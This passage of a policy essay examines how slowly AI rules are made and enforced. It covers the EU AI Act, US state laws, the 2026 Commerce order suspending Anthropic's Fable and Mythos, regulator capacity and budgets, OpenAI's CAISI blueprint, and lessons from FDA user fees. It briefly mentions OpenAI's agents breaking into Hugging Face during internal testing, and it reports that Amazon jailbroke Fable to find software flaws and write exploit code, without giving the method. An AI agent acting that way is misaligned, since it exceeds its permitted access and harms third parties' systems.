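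Much of the time passed after politicians had agreed on the rules. The EU took 39 months to agree on a text, then waited another 24 for the Commission's powers to begin. The wait for New York's law to take effect will be longer than the time it took to pass. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on the last day of its session, 3 January 2027, developers would need a federal safety framework 19 months after the first draft came out, which would be fast by comparison.

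### The pace of AI over the same months

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which the model fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) implies that this length doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic reported a doubling time of about four months.

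If the length of the tasks AI models can manage doubles every seven months, it would grow 512-fold in the 63 months between the Commission's proposal and the start of its enforcement powers. Models that could manage one-minute tasks at the start would be succeeded by models that could manage tasks of eight and a half hours. If the length doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year. New York's law will take effect slightly more than a year after the governor signed it.

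These figures give only a rough idea of the pace. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level the strongest models reached in the spring of 2026. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and a model that succeeds half the time may still be of little use to an employer. A law also doesn't become eight times more outdated when the length of the tasks models can complete grows eightfold. For example, a duty to report a break-in works much the same whether the model responsible can work alone for a minute or a day.

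Laws become outdated sooner when they assume the technology will take a particular form. The European Commission's proposed AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. ChatGPT came out 19 months later. A chatbot has no single intended use, so legislators had to add a chapter on the models behind it.

### Causes of delay, and who can use them

In Congress, a bill can wait indefinitely for a committee. Saxena reported that Jay Obernolte told a conference in September 2026 that getting the AI package through the House was "a frustratingly slow process". Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats had just asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. A committee can also limit bills it doesn't handle. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, some members wanted to authorize more money for CAISI than a House Appropriations Committee ceiling allowed, and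 a procedural rule blocked their amendments before anyone could formally offer them. A company that dislikes a bill may need to persuade only one committee chair not to schedule it, and the chair doesn't have to explain why.

Each stage a bill must pass is another chance to stop it. If a bill has a 70% chance of surviving each of four stages (a committee, the House, the Senate and the president), and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 24% chance of becoming law. The real odds are better than that, because a popular bill does well at every stage, but a company that opposes the bill still has to win only once to stop it. California also has committees, two chambers and a governor, yet it passed SB 53 in nine months. One party controlled all of them, so the number of stages may matter less than whether the people at each stage agree.

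Legislators often delay the start of a law deliberately. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, more than a year after the state adopted them. Waiting makes sense because few firms can audit a frontier developer today. Companies can use the time to prepare, or to lobby for a further delay, as they did before the Omnibus moved the EU's high-risk deadlines. A start date can also reward a quick release. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that AI systems sold in Europe before 2 August 2026 have until December to put machine-readable marks on their output, while newer systems must do so from their first day. A company could get up to four more months to comply by launching in July instead of August.

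Whoever writes a technical standard can hold up the duties that depend on it, as partly happened with the EU's high-risk duties. Governments can also cause delay by recruiting slowly. The AI Act told member states to set up a single contact point for market surveillance by August 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. A government that dislikes a law it failed to stop can weaken it by being slow to appoint anyone. Because the Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models, this delay mostly helps companies that build or use high-risk systems.

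Lawsuits can delay a rule, but they can also be too slow to stop one. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. About six months later a federal judge in California found the decision "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled in a separate case that the Pentagon had been justified in excluding Anthropic's models on national security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Such long litigation helps whichever side prefers the status quo, which here was the government.

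### The order against Fable and Mythos

The US government can act much faster when it doesn't need a new law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their strongest models, and explicitly avoided a licensing system. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two models made by one company.

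Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Mythos went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

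Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it doesn't name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

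On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

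Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June a second letter let some trusted organisations use Mythos again. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a single company to have a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such letters let Commerce avoid the public notice and comment that a general rule would need, and that Commerce had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

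The letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second covers exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that his letter never explained which military-intelligence uses Fable or Mythos would serve.

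It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Someone who uses Fable types a request and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have that power.

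The government's best reply is that a foreign company can ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the export rules don't treat compiled software as "released" just because a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it, and distillation seems closely parallel. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework at least plausible. The Harvard essay later called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

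No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian engineers, sued on 23 June, saying that losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). An order that lasts 18 days can do a lot of damage and end before a judge rules on it.

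### What speed cost

The government gave few reasons. Just Security noted that it did not publish the order or its legal basis. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials explained themselves mainly through the press and social media. David Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reports that senior officials called the controls a last resort.

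The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws that Amazon had got Fable to find. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic obviously wanted that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

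An administration official replied that the other models weren't threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. This argument has some merit, because the officials may have worried less about what Amazon had extracted than about what someone else might later extract from the same model. If so, they needed to know how well Fable's other safeguards would hold, which is a technical question. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House had recently told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders couldn't compare the order with the findings of the government's own experts.

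The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request (Khaleej Times, *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026), and no export order followed. The difference may have arisen because OpenAI agreed to what Anthropic had refused, or because Anthropic was already fighting the administration over the Pentagon contract. Without a published standard, nobody could tell whether officials were treating similar cases the same way. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

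The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and began work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, a new statute would have come far too late.

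The companies' role is uncomfortable for anyone who wants quick executive action. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised a problem on a call about another subject, and a day later a competitor of several large AI firms had lost its best product. Jassy may have acted from ordinary concern, and Amazon had a great deal of money at stake in Anthropic's success, but a company that can phone a cabinet secretary doesn't need a lobbying campaign to influence the government.

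Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Days before the order, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. After the order, the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would come closer to such a process, but even a provisional order could have lasted longer than the whole Fable dispute.

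### The Collingridge dilemma and the case for slowness

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

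The period when a frontier model is easy to regulate can be very short. Legion said it had built its product development around Fable, which had been public for three days when Anthropic shut it down. For open-weight models, the period ends at release because, as Straight Arrow News points out, a company that has downloaded one can keep running it indefinitely, whatever a government later decides. A rule for these models therefore has to come before release, when the evidence about harm is weakest.

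The dilemma sometimes favours delay. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within a year, its April 2022 law would have contained nothing about general-purpose models, and legislators would have had to reopen it almost at once. The slow procedure gave them time to notice the gap. Consultation can also catch practical mistakes. Anyone asked to comment on the June order could have told Commerce that Anthropic couldn't check nationality, and that a ban on foreign users would cut off American ones too.

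But more time helps only if people use it to learn or prepare. The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 used the time well. A year is also useful if companies prepare and an agency hires auditors. When a bill sits unread in a committee, nobody learns anything, while the models it would cover keep changing and their users come to depend on them.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, which is a sensible test for AI rules. A government can drop a reporting duty with little loss if it proves useless, but it can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copies. So the case for waiting is weakest for light duties that produce information, and stronger for rules that would fix how developers build their models.

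### Thresholds, expiry dates and delegated rules

The simplest remedy is a threshold that officials can update. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 8 × 10^25 next year, and a developer could then build an equally capable model without coming under SB 53, whose threshold is 10^26. Ordinary models could also come to exceed the threshold, and only the legislature can correct either error. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, so they could relieve companies whose ordinary models were covered but could not extend the law to capable models that fell below the thresholds.

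Expiry dates force legislators to look at a law again. The June draft of the federal bill, for example, limited its ban on state laws to three years. At a four-month doubling time, though, three years is nine doublings, as many as in the EU's whole 63 months at the older pace. An expiry date also changes who benefits from deadlock. If Congress doesn't act, the states regain their powers when a ban on state rules expires, and companies are freed from a safety duty when it expires. The industry therefore needs only to block one vote to end a safety duty that has an expiry date. It therefore makes sense to put short expiry dates on preemption and emergency orders, and to require a review of safety duties without ending them automatically.

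Legislators can also set a goal and let an agency write the details. The EU's Code of Practice took 11 months from the start of drafting to approval, compared with 39 months for the Act. But delegation moves decisions to a less public setting, where companies have more influence. In the United States, a broad delegation also makes lawsuits more likely, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024.

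The June order itself used delegated power. Congress had let Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology, and Lutnick used that authority within a day of Jassy's call to Bessent. A better delegation would require the agency to publish its reasons and apply the same test to every developer, and it would need an office able to run that test. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for writing its minimum requirements, about half the time the EU took over its Code, and the new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to start by hiring staff.

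## What regulators have to work with

Governance capacity includes staff, money, expertise, access to information, legal authority and independence, and a regulator can have plenty of one and almost none of another. The EU AI Office can demand information from any frontier developer but has only about 36 people to examine the most capable models. CAISI, the US centre that tests the same models, has respected experts but cannot compel anyone to act on their findings.

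### What each shortage slows

If companies must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, an agency short of money and staff will be slow to explain the rule, read the reports and check them, which are the steps that take the most hours. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later the government had still not settled which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan of the same name. A small staff also has to choose what to ignore. When the EU's enforcement powers began in August, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against spending all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, the risks then in the headlines.

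An agency can have enough people but lack the expertise to judge what it reads. Testing AI agents is hard even for specialists. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Until there is one, a regulator will probably use the developer's own tests, and the developer will know those tests' weaknesses better than the regulator.

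Kapoor's example also depends on access, because the tester has to see every step the agent took. When a company tests an agent internally, only the company has that record. California's Office of Emergency Services receives risk summaries that developers write, and SB 53 gives it no right to run its own tests. CAISI can run tests, but only because developers agree to them.

Legal authority matters most at the end of the process, because without it officials' findings are only advice, however good their tests are. Officials also need independence to act on their findings when a company or their own government would prefer that they didn't.

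A shortage in one part of a regulator's capacity can cancel the benefit of the others. In the earlier two-company game, slowing down was the better choice if the chance of detection, *p*, times the penalty, *F*, was greater than 1. That assumed the regulator punished every violation it detected. Let *q* be the chance that it does, so the expected penalty is *pqF*. Staff, expertise and access mainly raise *p*, the law caps *F*, and *q* depends heavily on the regulator's independence. With a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 2 if the regulator always acts, and both companies slow down. If political pressure means it acts only 40% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 and both race. Doubling the number of inspectors might raise *p* to 40% and the expected penalty to 1.6, which would be enough to slow both companies down, but adding inspectors would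 have no effect if *q* were zero.

### Six bodies compared

The table compares the main public bodies that oversee frontier developers. A dash means no separate figure is available for this work. The states' costs are hard to isolate because offices with many other duties, such as responding to wildfires, do most of the work.

| Body | Yearly money | Staff and expertise | Access to models | Legal authority | Independence |
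|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Small, with strong technical experts | Voluntary agreements | None over developers | Part of the Commerce Department, increasingly directed by the White House |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million | More than three times CAISI's staff | Voluntary agreements | None over developers | Part of the government, with close ties to the prime minister |
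| EU AI Office | – | About 145, some 36 of them on the most capable models | Can demand documents and access | The Commission can order corrections and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Part of the Commission, which faces pressure from Washington |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | – | – | Incident reports and confidential risk summaries | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Elected attorney general |
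| New York: new office in the Department of Financial Services | – | – | Published frameworks and incident reports, from 2027 | The attorney general can sue | Office under the governor, elected attorney general |
| Illinois: attorney general | – | – | Disclosures and incident reports, with outside audits from 2028 | The attorney general can sue | Elected attorney general |

News reports give different ratios for the British and American budgets because they count CAISI's money differently, but they imply roughly the same British budget. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Transformer also counts CAISI's share of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. That brings CAISI's total this year to about $15 million, and the British budget is almost six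 times as much, or a little under $90 million.

Both American figures are tiny next to the industry's revenue. At the run rate reported in August, Anthropic earned $10 million about every 80 minutes. The $40 million it gave to Public First Action would have covered CAISI's appropriation for four years. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $10 million on federal lobbying in the year to September 2026, about as much as the government spent on testing every developer's models.

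Two separate sources give similar figures for the EU's specialists. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes an evaluation unit of 36. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, published by Dagens PS, cites the AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate of around 35, out of about 145 people in the whole office by a Commission official's count. It adds that the work will probably need more than 150, which would mean quadrupling the unit, although the Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model.

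### CAISI in 2026

CAISI began the year with an unusually strong staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer reports that many consider CAISI's technical talent some of the strongest in Washington.

In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House asked him to resign four days into the job after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him within about a week.

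In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, they told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out its new executive order on early access to models. Hindustan Times names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among those who gave that instruction. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI's tests had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision later in June to restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

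In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. Commerce took part but CAISI did not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fall resigned as CAISI's director on 20 July. The administration gave no reason, though a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Straight Arrow News counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting director.

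In August members of Congress asked why the test reports had stopped. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA reported that a White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. CAISI still had no permanent director.

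Some of this secrecy may be justified. A detailed report on how well a model can break into computers could help people who want to use it for that, and a government designing a new testing system might want to pause publication until it has decided what is safe to release. But the administration has also withheld information about the testing system itself. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records of the administration's voluntary testing framework. In November it declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't see the government's results or check much of the procedure behind them.

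CAISI has little protection from an administration that wants to bypass it, because no statute sets out its duties or requires any official to consider its findings. It lost influence even though its appropriation stayed at $10 million for a third year and the loan gave it more to spend. With $100 million, it could have tested more models, but the White House could still have removed Burns after four days and stopped the reports in June.

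Like CAISI, UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Developers choose what to put in these documents, and CAISI may have reported problems privately, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a well-funded tester can have influence without legal authority if senior politicians want its advice. That influence could fade under a prime minister with other interests.

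Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to the president could likewise bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money. They may be right, but critics such as Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worry that officials will make decisions of great public consequence without explaining them. Even if CAISI gained influence, it might be unable to tell the public that the president is wrong.

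### What Congress might change

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would put CAISI and its current work into law. It would also authorise $20 million a year, double the present appropriation, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. He may actually have withdrawn it because of the House spending ceiling that blocked similar amendments. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the larger sum, so it has support in both parties.

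The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a leading American product. Each alternative has its own conflict of interest. The War Department, for example, buys AI models and spent much of 2026 in court with one of the companies that make them.

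### Pay and recruitment

Kratsios told the House science committee in July that people who can test frontier models can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants experts to come into government for "tours of duty", short periods of public service between other jobs. In Brussels, the EU's fixed pay scales are the obstacle to hiring, according to Dagens PS. A larger budget alone may not help, because the Commission could have funds for another hundred specialists and still be unable to offer them competitive salaries.

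Higher pay would also mean fewer testers unless the budget grew. For illustration, if an expert costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, a small budget of $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. At $500,000 each, it pays for 20.

Governments can compete for staff in other ways. A tester at CAISI or UK AISI can examine several companies' unreleased models, while an employee of one developer mostly sees that developer's own. Some people also want to do public work, and CAISI evidently found some. But they need to believe that the job will last and that someone will use the results. Burns's removal after four days can't have reassured them. Transformer suggests that a permanent legal basis would help CAISI attract people.

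His removal also shows how hard it is to find expertise and independence in the same person. Most people who have worked on frontier models have done so at one of a few companies. An administration that distrusts anyone from Anthropic rules out a large share of them, but one that hires from every developer will have officials examining their former colleagues' work. Officials on tours of duty may also expect to return to the industry, which gives them a reason not to offend it. Long waiting periods before officials can join a company they examined would reduce this risk but put off some applicants. Stable, well-paid government careers would be a better solution, though they would cost more.

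### OpenAI's case for a stronger CAISI

OpenAI has been the most visible corporate supporter of CAISI. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the full text of the company's June blueprint, asks Congress to make the centre permanent, fund it adequately and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. The model for this is CHIPS for America, the federal programme that subsidises chip factories. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official, and its testers would have access to classified computing systems. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI also privately asked administration officials to preserve CAISI's power, around the time the White House was restricting it.

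A competent tester would help OpenAI judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, since much of the knowledge required is secret. Established procedures would also make a sudden order like the one against Anthropic's models less likely, or at least easier to challenge with evidence. Lehane argued in July that CAISI could help prevent harm, so that safety would depend less on holding companies accountable afterwards. That exchange would benefit the public if the prevention worked, and it is also attractive to a company that could face large claims for damages.

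OpenAI also has an ordinary commercial interest. The blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. OpenAI already has a relationship with CAISI, while a foreign competitor or a small open-model developer might wait a long time for a test. The rule may be sensible, but it could also help OpenAI win government contracts.

The blueprint's details give some support to a less favourable reading, that OpenAI wants a friendly tester to avoid a stronger regulator. Once CAISI has enough capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the company could go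 ahead without penalty. With the federal framework in place, Congress would also displace state laws on the same risks. In 2025 OpenAI had already asked California to accept a voluntary agreement with CAISI in place of the state's own requirements.

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the test would bind companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. As a hypothetical example, suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation occupies one team for a month, and the deadline is also a month. CAISI can then complete 24 evaluations a year. If five developers each release eight models that need one, at least 16 of the 40 go out without a finished test. Doubling the teams raises capacity to 48 a year, but if six models arrive in the same month, two still miss the deadline. CAISI therefore needs spare capacity, because companies choose when to release. OpenAI wants to limit the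 requirement to the most capable models and set thresholds for retesting updated versions, which would reduce the number of evaluations.

The institute also points out that several of the things CAISI would measure, including loss of control and progress towards AI systems that improve themselves, have no agreed tests yet. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it is going to measure. That is probably unavoidable at first, because they have the models, but it would give them influence over how they are assessed.

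Other parts of the blueprint fit the unfavourable reading less well. A company that wanted only a harmless tester would have little reason to propose compulsory evaluations with published findings, yearly audits and enforceable consequences. OpenAI also says that the law shouldn't give companies a blanket exemption from liability. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi notes that OpenAI would rather give responsibility to CAISI than more power to the National Security Agency, and strongly agrees. A civilian agency can publish its findings more easily than a spy agency can. It may also be easier for companies to work with, so the preference fits either reading.

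Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic called for a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Both companies want a capable public tester, but only Anthropic's version would let the government overrule a developer. OpenAI's support for CAISI is therefore good evidence that it wants the government to have money and expertise, but only weak evidence that it wants the government to have authority. In September, OpenAI asked that models be required to pass safety evaluations before release, which could bring its position closer to Anthropic's, depending on who would decide whether a model had passed.

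Lehane wants the states to leave technical reviews to federal experts. The states now lack the resources for these reviews, partly because of budgets that legislators could change. If the states leave the reviews to CAISI and the White House then sidelines CAISI, nobody in the American government will do them independently.

### What user fees did to drug review

The best-measured precedent for paying a regulator to work faster is American drug approval. At the start of the 1990s, companies commonly waited more than two years for a decision on an ordinary new drug, and each month of waiting cost them sales. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they began paying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. A full application cost $100,000 in the first year. In return, the FDA promised that by 1997 it would complete 90% of standard reviews within 12 months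 and 90% of priority reviews within six. The agency could collect the fees only if Congress kept up its own funding, so that the fees would add to public money rather than replace it.

The General Accounting Office, as Congress's auditor was then called, examined the results in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). The number of reviewers of new drugs had risen by 77% in eight years. The median approval time for standard drugs with new active ingredients had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. But the FDA was still losing scientists faster than comparable agencies, and it was spending a smaller share of its resources on its other work.

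The fees came with more staff and with deadlines, so it is hard to know which made reviews faster. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) compared approval times with the size of the FDA's drug review staff over a longer period. It found that reviews got faster as the staff grew, and that it mattered little whether fees or ordinary appropriations paid for the staff. This suggests that a regulator could get faster without industry funding.

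Researchers disagree about whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found no statistically significant difference between the shares of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the law. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had taken about 56,000 even under extreme assumptions. But withdrawals are rare and reflect only the worst failures. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) found more reports of serious side effects for drugs that had gone through faster reviews.

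A narrower dispute is about the deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the two months before a deadline. Those drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with similar drugs approved at other times. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of those approved just before a deadline would be. The estimate was very imprecise because there were so few withdrawals. Its 95% confidence interval was 1.3 to 27.8, or from under 3% to about 36% in the same example. Drugs approved just before a deadline also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

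FDA staff replied that the study had used incorrect data for some drugs, and that they found no significant difference after correcting it. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems afterwards. It suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. Alternatively, difficult drugs may take longer to review, so more of them are still waiting when the deadline approaches. The evidence that deadlines rush approvals is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rush caused harm.

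For AI, the more useful lesson may be that Congress can decide on staff and deadlines separately. It could give CAISI more testers without setting a deadline after which a model may go on sale even if testing isn't finished. When the FDA misses a deadline, the company still has to wait for approval, yet reviewers seem to have hurried anyway. Under OpenAI's blueprint, missing the deadline would end CAISI's chance to affect the release, so its testers would be under more pressure to produce something in time. A company can still switch off a model if a late test finds a problem, unless it has already released the weights.

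Five developers could easily fund the testing with fees of $20 million each a year, which would give CAISI the $100 million that Obernolte thinks it needs. But drug companies accepted fees because they already needed the FDA's approval to sell a drug, and the fees sped up its decisions. A frontier developer can release a model without CAISI's permission, so it has much less reason to pay for a faster decision, and the fees wouldn't give CAISI the power to stop a release.

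Fees also give the companies that pay them a say in what the regulator does. Congress has to renew the FDA's drug fees every five years, and each time the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Dozens of drug companies share the cost. With only five large payers, one company could put a fifth of CAISI's fee income at risk by threatening to oppose renewal. A permanent levy based on revenue would weaken that threat.

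The choice of what to charge for would affect what CAISI examined. Until 2002, the FDA could spend the drug fees only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring the safety of drugs already in use. If developers paid a fee for each public release, the money would similarly go to tests before release. It might not cover models a company was still testing internally, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

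## Enforcing rules against companies that asked for them

A company guided by cost alone obeys a rule when obeying it costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. In the earlier illustration, a safety law costs a developer $20 million a year. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Even if California were certain to catch and fine the developer, it would save $19 million by ignoring the law, so the fine alone would not deter a single violation.

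The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion, the maximum is about $2.1 billion, and a 1% chance of that fine is enough to make the $20 million worth spending. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion in September, which is $1 million in under eight minutes. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure.

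The table shows the same calculation for four laws. The New York figures are the ones Governor Hochul's office gave when she signed the RAISE Act.

| Law | Largest penalty for one breach | Chance of a penalty that makes a $20 million duty worth obeying |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million | None is high enough |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | None is high enough |
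| FRONTIER Act, not passed, for a breach lasting 30 days | $30 million | 67% |
| EU AI Act, for a company with $70 billion in turnover | $2.1 billion | About 1% |

The European figure is a best case for the regulator. The AI Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company may have earned much less. On a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, and the necessary chance rises to just over 3%. The Commission can also impose less than the maximum. If the larger company expected a fine of a tenth of its maximum, the necessary chance would be nearly 10%.

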